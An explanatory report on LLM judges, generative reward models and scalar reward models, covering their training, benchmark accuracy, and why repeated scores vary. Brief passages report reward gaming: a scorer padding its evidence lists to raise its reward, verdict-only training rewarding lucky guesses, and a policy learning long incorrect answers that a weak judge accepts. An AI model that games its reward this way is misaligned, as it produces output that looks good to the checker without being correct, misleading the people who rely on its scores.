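# LLM judges and generative reward models as scorers of AI outputs: consistency, cost and reproducibility

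## What LLM judges and generative reward models are

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of AI systems by following instructions in its prompt, with no special training for the task. A generative reward model does similar work, but its developers have trained it on examples of judging. Both are scorers (models that grade outputs) and normally give their verdicts as text. The scalar reward model, an older kind of scorer, returns only a number.

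Teams use scorers because human graders are slow and expensive. A company that rewords its chatbot's instructions may want fifty thousand answers graded by the next morning, and may want to compare those grades with last spring's. Whether a scorer suits this work depends on whether it gives the same answer the same grade twice, how much its grades change when someone rewords the grading prompt, which way it is biased, what each grade costs, and whether it will still be available next year.

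### One answer, three scorers

In an invented example, a customer writes to an internet provider: "You charged me twice in March. How do I get the second payment back?" The company's AI assistant apologises, explains that duplicate charges usually disappear within five days, and invites the customer to write again if this one does not. The reply is courteous but wrong, because company policy is to refund a duplicate charge as soon as a customer asks.

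To use an LLM judge, the team writes a prompt containing a rubric, followed by the policy, the customer's message and the reply. The rubric is the written list of grading criteria: the reply should answer the question, agree with the refund policy and stay courteous. The prompt also specifies the output format. In the template that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the judge gives a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, so that a simple program can find the number. The judge might write that the reply is polite but makes the customer wait for money that is due immediately under the policy, and end with a 5, which the program stores.

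A scalar reward model gets the message and the reply, and usually nothing else. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common construction: developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. Suppose the number is 0.4. It has no fixed scale. The training data are pairs of responses in which people marked the better one, and training shapes only the gap between two scores r₁ and r₂:

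P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If another reply that simply announces the refund scores 1.7, the model's predicted probability that people would prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^−1.3), or about 79%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change this probability. The calculation doesn't use the refund policy, because the usual design has no input for it.

The input to a generative reward model is much like the judge's prompt. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains an instruction and two responses, and the model works through four stages in one pass. It lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into a rubric, compares the responses on each criterion, and ends with a justification of at most 60 words and a single letter, A or B. For the two refund replies, "makes the customer wait"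 would count as a material difference and an exclamation mark would not.

Other generative reward models write far less. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. A second version writes out its check of the solution before answering. In one example, a school problem, a man replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services, two of which cost $10 each before a discount. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each". A scalar model gave that solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative model wrote a critique that found the mistake and answered "No". Its score, averaged over several critiques, was 0.0015. The developers chose this example, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how often it works.

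An LLM judge and a generative reward model take the same form of input and produce the same form of output. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same prompt before and after training. In the prompt, a user had asked for two animals that live in the ocean. Assistant A named a dolphin and a shark, and Assistant B named sharks, whales and dolphins. The model chose B before training, as more detailed and comprehensive, but chose A after training, on the ground that the user wanted two animals.

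A fluent written critique is weak evidence that a judge's verdict is based on it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar models' critiques were to human ones and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, even in strong models. With only two possible verdicts, a model can reach the right one by luck or by a shortcut. The similarity measure probably marks down some sound critiques that made a different point from the human one.

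### Tokens, temperature and the form of the question

Language models produce text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each step the model assigns a number zᵢ to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula with a setting called temperature, γ, converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/γ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/γ)

Suppose the judge of the refund reply is about to write its rating and can choose only "5" (z = 2) or "6" (z = 1). At temperature 1 it writes 5 with probability 73%. That probability falls to 62% at temperature 2 and rises to 88% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should in principle always produce the same rating. In practice it sometimes does not, because of how servers run the arithmetic. Lambert calls temperature 0 a common trick for reducing the variance of ratings. Temperature does not apply to a scalar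 reward model, which samples no tokens. It also need not add randomness to a score read directly from the probability of "Yes", provided the model writes no critique first.

The refund reply got its 5 by pointwise scoring, in which the scorer grades one response by itself. In pairwise scoring, the scorer picks the better of two responses. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten chatbot versions, for example, make 45 pairs. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth, but they warn that it may miss small differences between two responses, and they expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. A scalar reward model scores pointwise, even though it is trained on pairs.

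A rubric may be written by the team, by another model, or by the scorer itself, as Chen and colleagues' model does for each pair. It can also break the grade into small decisions. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a judge that sees one criterion at a time and answers with a single token, True or False, and each True adds that criterion's weight to the score. This kind of rubric is easier to audit than a single score such as 5, but it can omit an important criterion. If the team had forgotten to list the refund policy, the courteous but wrong reply might have scored a 9.

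### Where they came from

Scalar reward models grew out of work on training language models with human preferences. To train InstructGPT, a 2022 model, OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. In the same year, Anthropic researchers replaced part of the human labelling with a language model that compared outputs against a written list of principles, a method they called Constitutional AI.

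The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng and colleagues in 2023, although they credit others who tried the practice earlier or at the same time. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay, and asked GPT-4 and other models to grade chatbots' answers. The method gained credibility because GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

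Some groups then began to train models for judging, and a few fine-tuned judges appeared in 2023. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues and Mahan and colleagues concurrently developed models that they both called GenRM. Mahan and colleagues made their generative reward model by taking an LLM judge, with a prompt based on MT-Bench's, and training it further on preference data.

### The dispute over names

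That ancestry helps explain why terminology varies across the literature. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls LLM-as-a-judge "the most common generative RM". Lambert treats the two terms as synonyms in a section heading. Other papers use "judge" as the broader term. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to graders, critics, verifiers and reward models, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) divides judges into generative ones, which are prompted or fine-tuned, and "discriminative" ones, which are scalar reward models.

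In contrast to all of these, Chen and colleagues treat LLM judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models as three separate families. They define the judge as an off-the-shelf model "without any task-specific training". *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same three families.

Some people classify scorers by output, which groups LLM judges with generative reward models because both generate text. Others classify them by training, which separates the two. Only the second classification is useful for comparing them, because we can't ask whether training a scorer to judge makes it more consistent if one name covers both trained and untrained models. This report therefore uses "generative reward model" for a model whose weights have been trained to judge and that gives its verdict in tokens, and "LLM judge" for a model that judges without that training.

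JudgeLM and Prometheus are borderline cases. Both are open models that their developers fine-tuned to grade, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* classifies them as "fine-tuned generative judges". They count as generative reward models if the test is whether a model was trained to grade, even when a user only makes quality reports with them and never uses their scores as rewards.

The opposite case is a general model that supplies a reward. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers used GPT-4o both to grade answers to a factual benchmark and to supply the reward during training, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. GPT-4o is an LLM judge in both roles, since supplying rewards does not change its weights. The researchers warn that a weak judge may accept long, incorrect answers as correct, and that a model trained on its rewards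 will learn to produce them.

Some generative reward models accept a rubric. Prometheus 2 grades against criteria the user supplies, and RewardAnything follows principles the user states in plain language at the time of scoring. These models receive the rubric in the prompt, as an LLM judge would, so the prompt's wording can affect their scores too.

One design, CLoud, fits neither category well because it writes a critique and then produces its score from a separate numerical layer. Liu and colleagues count it as generative, but "hybrid" seems more accurate. Providers of hosted models do not disclose everything they train on, so a general-purpose model may have been trained on many examples of grading. "Untrained" can therefore only mean that nobody is known to have trained the model as a scorer.

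### Three properties that vary separately

Scorers differ in whether they were trained to judge, whether they write reasoning before their verdict, and who holds their weights. The holder is either the user, who can store and run the weights for as long as they like, or a provider that offers access through an interface. These properties combine in more ways than the two combinations that people tend to picture, a hosted, untrained judge that writes out its reasoning and a small, trained reward model on the team's own machines. Mahan and colleagues based all the scorers they compared on a single open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and five of those scorers fill most of the table.

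| Trained to judge? | Reasoning before the verdict? | Weights | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Hosted | GPT-4 with the MT-Bench prompt | LLM judge |
| No | No | Hosted | GPT-4o answering with one letter | LLM judge |
| No | Yes | Held | Llama-3.1-8B with a judging prompt | LLM judge |
| No | No | Held | The same Llama, verdict token only | LLM judge |
| Yes | Yes | Held | The same Llama, trained to reason and judge | Generative reward model |
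| Yes | No | Held | The same Llama, trained on the verdict token | Generative reward model |
| Yes | No text at all | Held | The same Llama with a numerical layer | Scalar reward model |
| Yes | Either | Hosted | A trained scorer behind a vendor's interface | Depends on its output |

The two untrained Llama rows use identical weights, but one version reasons first and takes a vote over repeated samples. Mahan and colleagues call that version "LLM-as-a-judge" and the other "GenRM (base)". On UltraFeedback, a set of human-readable preference pairs, the former picked the preferred response 67.75% of the time and the latter 52.25%. The gap reflects the reasoning and voting, though the labels might suggest that a judge outperformed a generative reward model.

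*RubricBench* (2026) lists both scalar models, such as ArmoRM, and generative models, such as RM-R1, with downloadable weights. A downloadable model is only "held" if the user downloads it. A team that calls Llama through a cloud provider is using a hosted model and is exposed to any changes the provider makes.

### Words for measurement

Repeatability means that the same scorer returns the same score when given the same input and settings again. Reproducibility is stricter and means that someone else, or the same team a year later, can obtain the same scores. Even a perfectly repeatable hosted judge may become impossible to reproduce after the provider retires it. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that future versions of GPT-4 might not return the judgments they had published. Validity means that the score measures the quality it is meant to measure.

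Authors use "reliability" for several different properties. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, splits it into the stability of one judge over repeated runs and the agreement between different judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes validity and resistance to bias in the term. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines it as a ratio, where 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects real differences in quality and 30% is measurement error.

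Bias and variance are two ways for a score to be wrong. A simple model writes the score as

s = q + b + e

where q is the grade the answer deserves, b is a constant lean and e is random noise that averages to zero. The average squared error is then b² plus the variance of e. If the refund reply deserves a 5 and the scorer has a lean of +1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, single runs scatter around 6. Averaging 16 independent runs cuts the noise to 0.2, and the team now has a very steady 6. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found this pattern in practice: each judge was precise about scores that were wrong in its own direction, and repeating the scoring only sharpened the biased estimate. The constant b is a simplification, though. Subtracting each judge's average harshness narrowed the gap to human graders in that study without closing it.

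A scorer that gives every reply a 7 has zero variance, and anyone can reproduce its results at no cost. But its scores contain no information about the replies. The refund reply, the corrected reply and a reply in the wrong language all get a 7, so a test between two chatbot versions always ends in a tie. Ranking scorers only by the agreement between repeated runs would place this one above every real one.

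Real scorers can be stable under irrelevant changes yet respond weakly to changes in quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how stable verdicts were under changes that should not matter, such as formatting, and how responsive they were when the quality under test changed, both on a scale up to 1. Among judges that scored at least 0.90 for stability, the figures were 0.945 for stability and 0.319 for responsiveness. Chen, Chen and colleagues also prove that the two are independent, so even perfect stability does not guarantee any responsiveness.

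A low coefficient can mislead too. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that some teams compute from a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on rubric items. In its example the judge gets 0.52, which looks poor, but a scorer that made no errors would get the same value, because KR-20 depends largely on which answers are in the set. Measuring how much a judge varies requires scoring the same answers again after rerunning the judge, rewording the prompt or swapping the model.

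## How generative reward models are trained, and whether training beats prompting

Methods for training a generative reward model differ mainly in where the written reasoning comes from and whether training rewards only the final verdict or the reasoning too.

### Training on a Yes or a No

Zhang and colleagues published the simplest recipe in 2024. They took correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, in equal numbers, and trained Gemma, a family of small open models from Google, to answer "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. This is ordinary next-token training. For a problem x, a solution y and the Yes-or-No question I, the loss on one example is

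loss = −ln p(right verdict | x, y, I)

Suppose the solution is wrong and the model gives "No" a probability of only 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training changes the weights to bring this number down, and once "No" has a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11. The score of a new solution is the probability of the other word:

r = p(Yes | x, y, I)

Zhang and colleagues also added correct solutions to the training data for the model to imitate. This improved its verdicts, but adding too many solutions made them worse.

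In the second version the model writes a critique v before the verdict. The probability of "Yes" now depends on which critique the model happens to write, so the score is an average over K of them:

r = (1/K) Σₖ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ, I)

Suppose the model writes four critiques of a wrong solution. Three identify the error and give "Yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The fourth misses it and gives 0.96. The average is 0.26, which is low enough to rank the solution below a correct one. A single run would have a one-in-four chance of returning 0.96. In one published example, a solution fails to convert 90 minutes into hours. A scalar model scored it 0.84, while the average over 32 critiques was 0.25, about what it would be if eight of them missed the error.

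Another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the critiques for school maths. Keeping only critiques that end in the right verdict is a weak filter, because a guess is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote each critique, then filtered the critiques by verdict. The Gemma model never received the reference solution, so it had to learn to find errors without one.

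They tested the trained scorer, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, by having it pick one of many solutions that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Gemini alone solved 73% of the problems, and the scorer's picks raised this to 93.4%. The scorer also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as an LLM judge, although the judge was a more capable model. Both reasoned and voted 32 times, which matters because reasoning and voting alone can account for a gap of 15 points, as Mahan and colleagues showed with two untrained Llama scorers. But Gemini 1.0 Pro dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about today's judges.

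Mahan and colleagues, also in 2024, trained their model on its own reasoning instead of using an outside teacher. The model judges each pair of responses several times. One variant trains it to reproduce the reasoning that led it to choose the response people preferred. Another pairs reasoning that reached the correct verdict with reasoning that reached the wrong one, and trains the model to make the former more likely. Neither variant needs anyone to write critiques, but both treat bad reasoning as a good example if it happens to reach the correct verdict.

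### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Most recipes since 2025 use reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several judgments of the same pair, a program gives each a reward r, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If six of eight judgments are right and two are wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0 respectively, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgment then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the right judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and that pair provides no training signal.

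*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed reward. The model reasons, then scores each of two answers from 1 to 10. It earns 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for putting the answers in the right order, but loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It can earn up to 1 more for scores close to the labels, and 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the labelled gap. If the labels are 8 and 5, a verdict of 7 and 4 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, and a verdict of 5 and 6 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Removing the closeness and gap rewards lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about five points, so rewarding more than the order of the answers apparently helped. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning, however, lowered F1 by almost four points.

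RM-R1, another reasoning model from 2025, learns first from reasoning written by stronger models and then through reinforcement learning. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the second stage as GRPO on "chain-of-rubrics judgments". For a chat request, the model writes a rubric before comparing the responses, and for a maths question, it first solves the problem itself.

DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published in 2025, writes its own principles for each request, critiques the responses against them and gives each response a score. Its developers first fine-tuned it on its own filtered judgments, then used reinforcement learning. At scoring time, it repeats this process several times and adds up the scores. A second, scalar model estimates which judgments are reliable, and only those count towards the totals. For example, four runs might score responses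 A and B as 7–5, 6–6, 8–5 and 3–8, which gives a 24–24 tie. If the second model rejects the 6–6 and 3–8 runs, A wins 15–10. The result therefore depends on whether the second model rejected the right runs.

The first stage of this training seems to have added little accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists 84.5% on the RewardBench benchmark for the version that was only fine-tuned, compared with 83.4% for DeepSeek's own LLM-judge baseline and 86.7% for GPT-4o.

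### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Rewarding a model for the right verdict also reinforces lucky guesses and shortcuts. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model came with a flawed critique, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the research from 2026 tries to address this problem by supervising the steps before the verdict.

Wang and colleagues compare the model's critique with a human one. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right one earns 1, and a right one whose main arguments match the human critique earns a bonus. Human critiques are scarce, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for pairs that have none. Across seven benchmarks their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4%, against 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, but its seven columns don't average to that.)

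Chen and colleagues built the training examples for RightDiff with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. This teacher lists the differences between two responses, and then writes the rubric without access to the responses themselves. A teacher that could still read them might simply write criteria to justify a first impression. Chen and colleagues discard any example whose verdict disagrees with the human label or whose quotations don't appear in the responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward is a product:

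R = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match with the reference evidence / number of reference items)

If there are four reference items and the model's claims match three of them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a correct verdict gets a reward of 2.4/4 = 0.6. A wrong verdict gets 0, however good the list. The model could raise its reward by listing every difference it can find, so the reward counts at most as many claims as there are reference items. Without this limit, the model listed 8.1 differences per pair on average, up from 3.3.

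Starting from the same fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, a test with stylistic distractions. The share of correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Training with the full reward instead raised RM-Bench accuracy to 76.1% and reduced that share to 5.1%.

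STEP-GRM, from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, checks the scorer's judgment on each criterion separately. A separate frozen model receives the two responses and one criterion, without the final verdict, and outputs A, B or tie. If the scorer favors A on all four criteria but the frozen model outputs A, A, tie and B, the scorer gets half of the reward for agreement. On a set of pairs with human feedback, verdict-only training lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, even though final verdicts improved. STEP-GRM reached 65.8%.

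Both teams applied reinforcement learning only to pairs that the partly trained model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same pair.

Su and colleagues address a different weakness, interference between subjects. They train separate specialist models for maths, code and safety, then have a single student model write critiques. The specialist in each critique's subject provides a training signal for every token, based on how likely the specialist would have been to write that token. Across eight benchmarks, this method beat training on mixed data by about 5% in relative terms.

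A rubric-following scorer from Huawei needs a different kind of training, because each task comes with its own rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorer to grade answers to questions about images. For a criterion that a program can check, such as a time or a number, the scorer only extracts the value from the answer. For a vaguer criterion, it awards 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy per criterion was 71.7% before training, 94.3% after fine-tuning on examples and 95.0% after reinforcement learning. Part of this gain came from fewer procedural errors. The untrained model chose the wrong scoring method or the wrong checking program 18% of the time, and a better prompt might have prevented some of those failures. On the vaguer criteria, where such errors matter less, accuracy still rose from 77.0% to 93.1%.

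### Accuracy against LLM judges

The newest papers mostly report results on four public tests. In one, RewardBench, the scorer must pick the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning. Another, RM-Bench, adds differences in style that should not affect the verdict. A third, RewardBench 2, from 2025, is harder because in most of its tasks the scorer must pick the one good response out of four, so a random guess is right only 25% of the time.

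*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) checks judges' verdicts against objective correctness. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one correct and one incorrect answer in much the same style. A judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error.

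Under that rule, a judge that guessed at random in each order would be right both times only 25% of the time, but Tan and colleagues compare judges with a guessing rate of 50%. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so its preference doesn't depend on the order, and a random guess would be right 50% of the time. The test therefore gives scalar models a slight advantage.

Most of the early trained judges did badly on it. JudgeLM scored between 25% and 36% depending on its size, and Prometheus 2 between 35% and 40%. Skywork's judges, trained from Llama 3.1, scored 53% and 57%, about level with prompted GPT-4o at 57%. Scalar models reached 59–64%. General reasoning models with no known training as judges scored highest, with DeepSeek-R1 at 73% and OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high setting, at 81%.

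On RewardBench 2, Wang and colleagues' trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.7%, and RM-R1 at the same size scored 72.6%. Prompted GPT-5 scored 83.4% and prompted o3 scored 80.1%. Two scalar models, one with only 8 billion parameters, scored 80–81%, so writing a critique did not guarantee better verdicts. Averaged over all seven benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 74.6%, o3 73.4%, their own model 73.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.3%.

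RightDiff and STEP-GRM appear to show that training beats prompting, since both report higher averages over RewardBench and RM-Bench than any LLM judge in their tables. The three LLM judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, are all from 2024. On RewardBench alone, RightDiff (86.1%) is slightly behind GPT-4o (86.7%), so its higher average comes from RM-Bench. Neither table includes Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as a judge, although it would have been an obvious comparison because both teams were already running it to write training examples.

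| Trained generative scorer | Test | Score | Best LLM judge in the same comparison | Judge's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 7B | PandaLM (F1) | 75.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 72.5 | January 2025 |
| Skywork judge, 70B | JudgeBench | 57.4 | o3-mini (high), 80.9 | January 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues' model, 32B | RewardBench 2 | 78.7 | GPT-5, 83.4 | August 2025 |
| RightDiff, 8B | RewardBench and RM-Bench, mean | 81.1 | GPT-4o, 79.6 | August 2024 version |
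| STEP-GRM, 8B | RewardBench and RM-Bench, mean | 81.5 | GPT-4o, 79.6 | August 2024 version |

JudgeLRM had a higher F1 than DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human labels slightly more often, 78.7% of the time against 78.3%.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) lists RewardBench 2 scores of 64.9% for GPT-4o, 72.3% for GPT-4.1 and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4. Wang and colleagues' model would beat all three, but it loses to GPT-5. GPT-5 was more than a year old by December 2026, and the trained models would probably compare less well with current frontier models. Wang and colleagues used newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, only to judge the chatbots they trained with their scorer.

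### Must a trained scorer win?

A trained judge may be less accurate than the prompted model it started from, even though training adjusts that model's weights to make its judgments more accurate.

Comparisons that hold the starting model fixed mostly show that training improves a judge. On JudgeBench, Skywork's training raised Llama 3.1 from 40.9% to 53.4% at 8 billion parameters and from 52.3% to 57.4% at 70 billion. JudgeLRM's training raised its starting model's F1 on PandaLM from 59.8 to 75.1. Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% on RewardBench 2 before training. The gains are large enough to matter to anyone who has to run a small model on their own machines.

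But the argument fails if the labels are poor, the task doesn't resemble the training data, or the rival model is much stronger than the starting model.

Training labels don't have to be perfect. JudgeLRM was trained on GPT-4's scores, yet agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, with an F1 of 75.1 against 61.8. The GPT-4 figure comes from an older paper and probably reflects a different prompt, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' small scorer also surpassed the model that wrote its critiques, with the help of reference solutions and known answers. But labels can't teach a distinction they don't contain. A verdict of A or B gives no reasons, which is why RightDiff became worse on RM-Bench when its training rewarded only verdicts. Tan and colleagues also suspect that the preference data behind many trained judges has too few hard examples to improve reasoning. Yu and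 colleagues' 95% measures agreement with the pooled votes of frontier models, so it can't show that a scorer trained to copy those votes is more accurate than the models themselves, though it may be cheaper.

How closely a judge's training data resembles the material it will score seems to matter more than most differences between training recipes. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with critiques. On HelpSteer3's validation pairs, the model scored 83.2%, level with o3 and slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 82.5%. On RewardBench 2, the same model trailed GPT-5 by almost five points. Su and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model only on maths raised its maths accuracy on RewardBench from 86.6% to 96.4% but reduced its safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code to the training data lowered safety accuracy to 68.0%.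 When they added safety pairs as well, safety accuracy rose to 82.2%, but maths accuracy was down to 92.6%.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a starker result on a more distant task, in which scorers ranked two, three or four long research reports that AI agents had written on the same question. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt scored 78.9% overall, the best scalar model scored 63.8%, and Prometheus 2, the only trained generative judge in the test, scored 36.4%. On simple pairs, Prometheus 2 was right 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. These results are weaker evidence against training in general because Prometheus 2 is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. The correct rankings also came largely from the scores of other LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, before people checked them, which may have favored prompted models, especially Gemini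 models.

Changing the language of the task seems to do little harm to a judge's skill at comparing answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 prompted models on Korean answers and found that their scores on the English RewardBench were a better predictor of their judging than their knowledge of Korean was. Knowledge doesn't carry over with the skill, and both general and fine-tuned judges missed false statements and errors about Korean culture. In the refund example, a scorer trained on English chat might therefore handle a Korean complaint quite well but not know the local refund rules.

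The argument for training most often fails because it compares a model with its own trained version, while a team usually chooses between a small model it can train and a much larger one it can only prompt. A small trained model can still score higher than a larger prompted one. On JudgeBench, a scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, ahead of GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues' model narrowly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on average. Such leads rarely last, because general models become better judges as they get better at the tasks themselves. When Tan and colleagues had several models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the answers, the two scores were close. GPT-4o scored 54.6% at solving and 56.6% at judging, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. In coding, however, all four models they tested solved more problems than they judged correctly.

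Training the strongest general model as a judge would probably make it better than the prompted version on tasks like those in its training data, but only the provider, or a customer the provider allows to fine-tune the model, can do that. For everyone else, a trained scorer keeps the accuracy it had when training ended, while the hosted alternative changes with each release. On RewardBench 2, Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scores 14 points above GPT-4o but five points below GPT-5, which was released a year after that version of GPT-4o.

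## Why the same input can get different scores

An LLM judge may give a reply a 5 on Monday and a 6 on Tuesday, even though the reply, the rubric and the model are unchanged. One cause is sampling, the random choice of tokens at any temperature above 0. Another is rounding in the server's arithmetic, which varies with how busy the server is and can change a score even at temperature 0.

### Sampling

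In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much an LLM judge's scores varied when it scored the same response repeatedly. The judge scored 30 chatbot responses for sycophancy, five times each at each of three temperatures. Ten responses were extremely flattering, ten were neutral and ten were the opposite of flattering. The five scores for a response had an average standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1.

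The noise was uneven across responses. At temperature 0.5 the median standard deviation was still 0, so more than half of the responses got the same score all five times. The mean was 0.59, so the standard deviations of the others must have averaged at least 1.2.

The judge still ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures. The correlation between its scores and the intended level of flattery stayed between 0.88 and 0.89. But each score was an average of five runs, and the researchers had made the responses as different as they could, so a single run might not separate two similar versions of a chatbot.

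Averages over many answers move even less. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 physics answers with the correct solutions in its prompt. Its average marking error stayed between 0.110 and 0.112 as the temperature rose to 0.8. Changes in individual marks can cancel out in the average, so a steady average is weak evidence that any particular mark was stable.

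Temperature 0 removes sampling, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) both found that hosted judges still change some of their verdicts at that setting. How much they vary depends on the model. When *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) repeated the grading of 15 Thai law essays at temperature 0, Claude 4.6 Opus's scores did not change, while GPT-5.4 Pro's had an average standard deviation of 0.39.

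### Rounding and server load

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that rounding removes it when the computer adds the two. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

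A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce every token, and the order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers, a, b, c and d. With one request in the batch, the GPU may split the list between two processing units to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both units have enough work without splitting any list, so each adds the numbers in a list one after another, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

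Suppose the machine keeps three significant digits and the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them in pairs, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If it adds them one at a time from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. The exact answer is 1,012.

The same input can get different scores because a request's numerical result can depend on the other requests the server batches with it, and a user can't control how many other people are sending requests. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a more popular explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and so does rerunning a model on an identical batch. Removing the variation requires batch invariance, which means that a request's result does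 not change with the rest of its batch. Standard serving software lacks this property.

The differences are usually far too small to matter, but at temperature 0 they can change the rating when two tokens are almost tied. If the judge's numbers for "5" and "6" are 2.0001 and 2.0000, a shift of 0.0002 can change the rating from 5 to 6.

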